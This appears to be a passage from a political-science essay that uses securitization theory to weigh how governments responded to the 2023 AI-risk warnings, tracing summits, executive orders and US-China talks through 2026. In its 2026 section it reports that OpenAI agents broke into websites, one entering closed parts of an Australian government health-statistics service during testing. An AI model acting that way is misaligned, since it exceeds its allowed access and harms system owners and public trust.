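At the end of 1947, a historian would have called the scientists' campaign for international control of atomic energy a failure. The Soviet Union had blocked the Baruch Plan, and both governments were working on bombs. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and within a year they had set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Viewed from 1968, the alarm of 1945 and 1946 looks like the start of slow, partial progress toward controlling nuclear weapons.

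The Cold War, which Buzan and Wæver treat as a macrosecuritization, also took years to form. President Truman promised to support nations resisting communism in March 1947, but the United States rearmed on a large scale only after war broke out in Korea in June 1950. The war on terror, by contrast, took shape within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. There is no standard interval after which scholars can safely treat an episode as over, and a shock can change the outcome quickly. An analyst's choice of end date for the 2023 episode can therefore largely determine how they classify it.

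### What each verdict leads one to expect

The three verdicts depend on later events to different degrees. The failure of a securitization can be dated, for example to the day in September 2023 when the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Nobody could have confirmed a riskification that early, because its measures have to last. An incomplete macrosecuritization has no natural end, because Sears's test of whether states have done enough stays open for as long as the danger lasts.

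That openness can make the idea of an incomplete macrosecuritization impossible to disprove, since its defenders can call each quiet year a stall and each new alarm a revival. They have to say in advance what evidence would count against it. The expectations below follow from the general theories, but none of the theorists stated them about AI.

| Verdict on 2023 | In quiet years | After a serious incident | Evidence against it |
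|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete macrosecuritization | Rivalry shapes policy, though officials still mention a common danger | The great powers return to the subject together, but stop where agreement would cost either an advantage | They ignore the incident, or the common danger changes how they compete |
| Riskification | Testing and reporting continue under new governments | Governments extend the routines | The routines lapse or nobody uses them |
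| Failed securitization | The theme has no official sponsors | Officials treat the incident as a crime or a technical fault | Governments take up the same claim again |

### The sponsors withdraw, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, recalls this agreement as a precedent. In the same month, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the project's aim of "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Together, these events fit an incomplete macrosecuritization well, because the point on which the two presidents agreed set neither country back in the AI race.

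President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the legal duty to report on the largest models after less than fifteen months. The revocation is weak evidence that the 2023 warning failed, because it reflects Trump's view of the policy in 2025 rather than what Biden had accepted in 2023. A president can only revoke a measure that somebody has adopted, and if the revocation counts as desecuritization, the issue must first have left ordinary bargaining.

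France hosted the next full summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris that February. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that organisations working on security threats had to present their work in hotels around the city because the programme had no place for it. Speakers at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction. He also cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted the final statement not mention existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped the summit would continue the work of Bletchley, so he had reason to be disappointed. But MacCarthy (2025) describes the same change with pleasure in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, and since the two disagree about whether the change was good, the facts they agree on are probably right.

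The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement. Their refusal was not clearly a rejection of the warning, because the statement was mostly about innovation. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security. MacCarthy regretted the two refusals because he thought the signatures would have confirmed that governments no longer cared about speculative dangers. Vice President JD Vance's speech is better evidence of withdrawal, since he told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain had not gone so far. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

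MacCarthy also argues that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. They therefore adopted the broad phrase "AI safety", which satisfied the people who feared extinction and let officials work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. If he is right, governments neither accepted nor rejected the claim, and the Paris summit only made this visible. But he offers no evidence from the officials themselves. He infers their motives in 2023 from a summit held fifteen months later, after the American and British governments had both changed.

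After Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacCarthy thought the new British name matched the work the institute had already been doing. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees a sharp turn. She reports that the American standards agency told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and that the United States did not join the second and third joint tests run by the international network of institutes. Britain helped to lead both tests. The two accounts are compatible if American policy changed more than British policy did. In July 2025 the renamed British institute announced a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, which is hard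 to reconcile with Rachovitsa's view that it now dealt only with security against malicious actors.

The testing continued. Late in 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and Britain signed a new agreement with Anthropic when it renamed its institute. Legislators meanwhile made some of the reporting compulsory. The European Union's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month later California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed a law that requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the order Trump had revoked.

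Someone who took the episode to end at the close of 2025 could have defended two verdicts. Washington's political leaders had dropped the theme, which is consistent with a failed securitization, but the agencies, the states and the Europeans had kept the routines, as one would expect after a riskification. Little that year suggested any kind of macrosecuritization.

### Incidents and new warnings in 2026

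Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted in 2025 that a major security incident involving a powerful model might make governments take the risks more seriously. Something close to such an incident happened in 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into websites. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during internal training and testing in June. OpenAI found no sign that patient records had been opened. Nobody died in these incidents, and they were nothing like the Cuban missile crisis, but in 2023 the signatories could point only to what might happen.

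Some governments and companies had begun to act before the incidents became widely known. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that is sceptical of the warnings, describes an executive order that Trump issued at the start of June. The order told agencies to develop a classified procedure for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of such models could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and officials had also considered an approval system like the one for medicines.

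The president who had cancelled his predecessor's reporting rule was now setting up tests before release. This strongly supports a riskification, with two qualifications. Companies could decline to take part, and the procedure belonged to the national security agencies, which were concerned with the safety of the United States. The second point matters more to the case for a macrosecuritization, because Corry's theory of riskification does not require that humanity be the thing at risk.

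Two days after the order, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. The company was worried that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human help. The Internet Governance Project calls this a revival of the 2023 pause letter and repeats its objection that no state would trust its rivals enough to stop, or let them inspect its most advanced hardware. It adds that when it tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying the source of cyberattacks, people knew well enough what the body would need to do, but rival states would not commit to one. The Project does not share Sears's fear, but it explains failure in the same way he does.

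Some laboratories did pause later. OpenAI interrupted part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September the Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The laboratories' refusal to pause in 2023 had been the best evidence for a failed securitization, and these later pauses do not necessarily overturn that verdict. OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of particular systems, and a bad result was also the trigger for a halt in the companies' safety policies of autumn 2023. It would decide for itself how long the pause lasted, and its competitors did not have to follow.

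The warnings also returned to the forums used in 2023. Employees of AI firms published a letter in July. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, where one of Anthropic's founders had spoken three years earlier. The same month, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it resembles the July 2023 commitments more than the state laws, such as New York's law on the most advanced models, which takes effect in January 2027.

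By November the original demand had a sponsor in Congress. On the 22nd Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of handing society over to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. She was one Democrat in a chamber her party did not control. Trump, speaking in China a few days earlier, had called the technology "almost completely good", said it had some bad elements people needed to watch, and rejected any "globalist regulation". A failed securitization can have sponsors like Ansari for decades. Trump's position fits the third reading less well, because he now conceded a danger, if only a small one.

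### Washington and Beijing talk again

The hardest test for an incomplete macrosecuritization was whether the great powers would return to the subject together, and they did. China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

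The channel resembles the line Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, though officials left much of it undefined. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who gave the clearest reason for a channel. If an AI agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure by itself, the government responsible would need a way to convince the other that it was not attacking. A channel for this purpose would guard each state against the other's mistakes, and a government could want one without believing that AI threatens humanity.

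Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". This broader, vaguer wording is closer to the fears of 2023 than Bessent's rule about military operations, but it contains no commitment that another government could check.

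It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI on 1 December, lists the year's meetings between the two presidents and a new quarrel over business and chips, but doesn't mention AI talks on 27 November. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, because the leaders had just discussed AI themselves and expected to meet again in Miami in December.

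The rivalry is much better documented. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Beijing called it economic coercion. Washington had also tightened the controls two weeks before Bletchley in 2023. In both years the two governments endorsed a common concern about AI while the United States tried to slow China's progress.

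Max suggests, about AI in general, that cooperation and competition can go on side by side as separate areas of policy. At least on the American side, one department was responsible for both. Bessent's Treasury was leading the talks with China, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that it also wrote the new chip rule with the National Security Council. The Treasury saw no need to trade one for the other, and Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

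Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Straits Times, thought that Trump's confidence in that lead made him more willing to talk. This fits Sears's view that a government makes concessions more easily when no challenger seems about to overtake it. It also suggests that the talks could cover little, because if Washington will discuss AI safety only while it is ahead, it has a reason to keep the controls that hold China back, and China has a reason to resent the terms. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

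### A continuation or a new attempt?

The events of 2026 can support the case for an incomplete macrosecuritization only if they belong to the same process as the warnings of 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Security Council were involved in both years, and people again discussed a pause. The Internet Governance Project plainly thinks the 2026 events were a repeat of those in 2023.

The causes had changed, though, from new products in 2023 to break-ins that governments and companies had to explain by 2026. The demands had changed too, since Anthropic asked for the ability to pause rather than an immediate halt. Several of the most important listeners were also new, above all Trump.

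The classification depends partly on the theory. On Balzacq's account of sustained persuasion, the warnings of 2023 and 2026 can easily form one campaign. Under the 1998 definition, the 2026 warnings are new moves. This is the more cautious choice here, because a government that had ignored the 2023 letters entirely would still have had to respond when an AI agent got into a public database.

The earlier episode may still have shaped the response. When the incidents came, Britain already had a testing institute, the companies already had written procedures for halting work, and American and Chinese officials had attended the Bletchley summit. Without these, they might have reacted more slowly or differently. To show a causal link, a scholar would need more than a resemblance between the two years. They would need evidence that people in 2026 used what others had built in 2023, for example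 that negotiators started from the Bletchley text.

### What later events can reveal about 2023

Later conduct doesn't always reveal whether people believed a warning when they heard it. Someone who buys a fire extinguisher after a kitchen fire may have ignored every earlier warning, while someone who throws one away when moving house may have bought it because he believed the warnings. Trump's order of June 2026 is like the purchase after the fire. His revocation of January 2025 is something like throwing the extinguisher away, except that he was revoking his predecessor's order.

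Acceptance is specific to an audience and a time. To establish whether the laboratories, Biden's government or the Chinese leadership accepted the claim in 2023, a scholar needs records from that year, or at least testimony about it. A treaty signed in 2035 could not settle what Biden's advisers thought in 2023, though a memoir published that late could. Scholars would need to treat such testimony with care, because officials who have lived through the incidents of 2026 have an interest in remembering that they took the danger seriously all along.

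The same restriction does not apply to a riskification. The survival of testing under new governments in Britain and the United States and the fall of Biden's reporting rule both bear directly on that verdict. An analyst can keep the two questions apart by using early November 2023 to judge what the audiences had accepted and the latest date with good records to judge whether the measures endured. Sears's test has to stay open at both dates.
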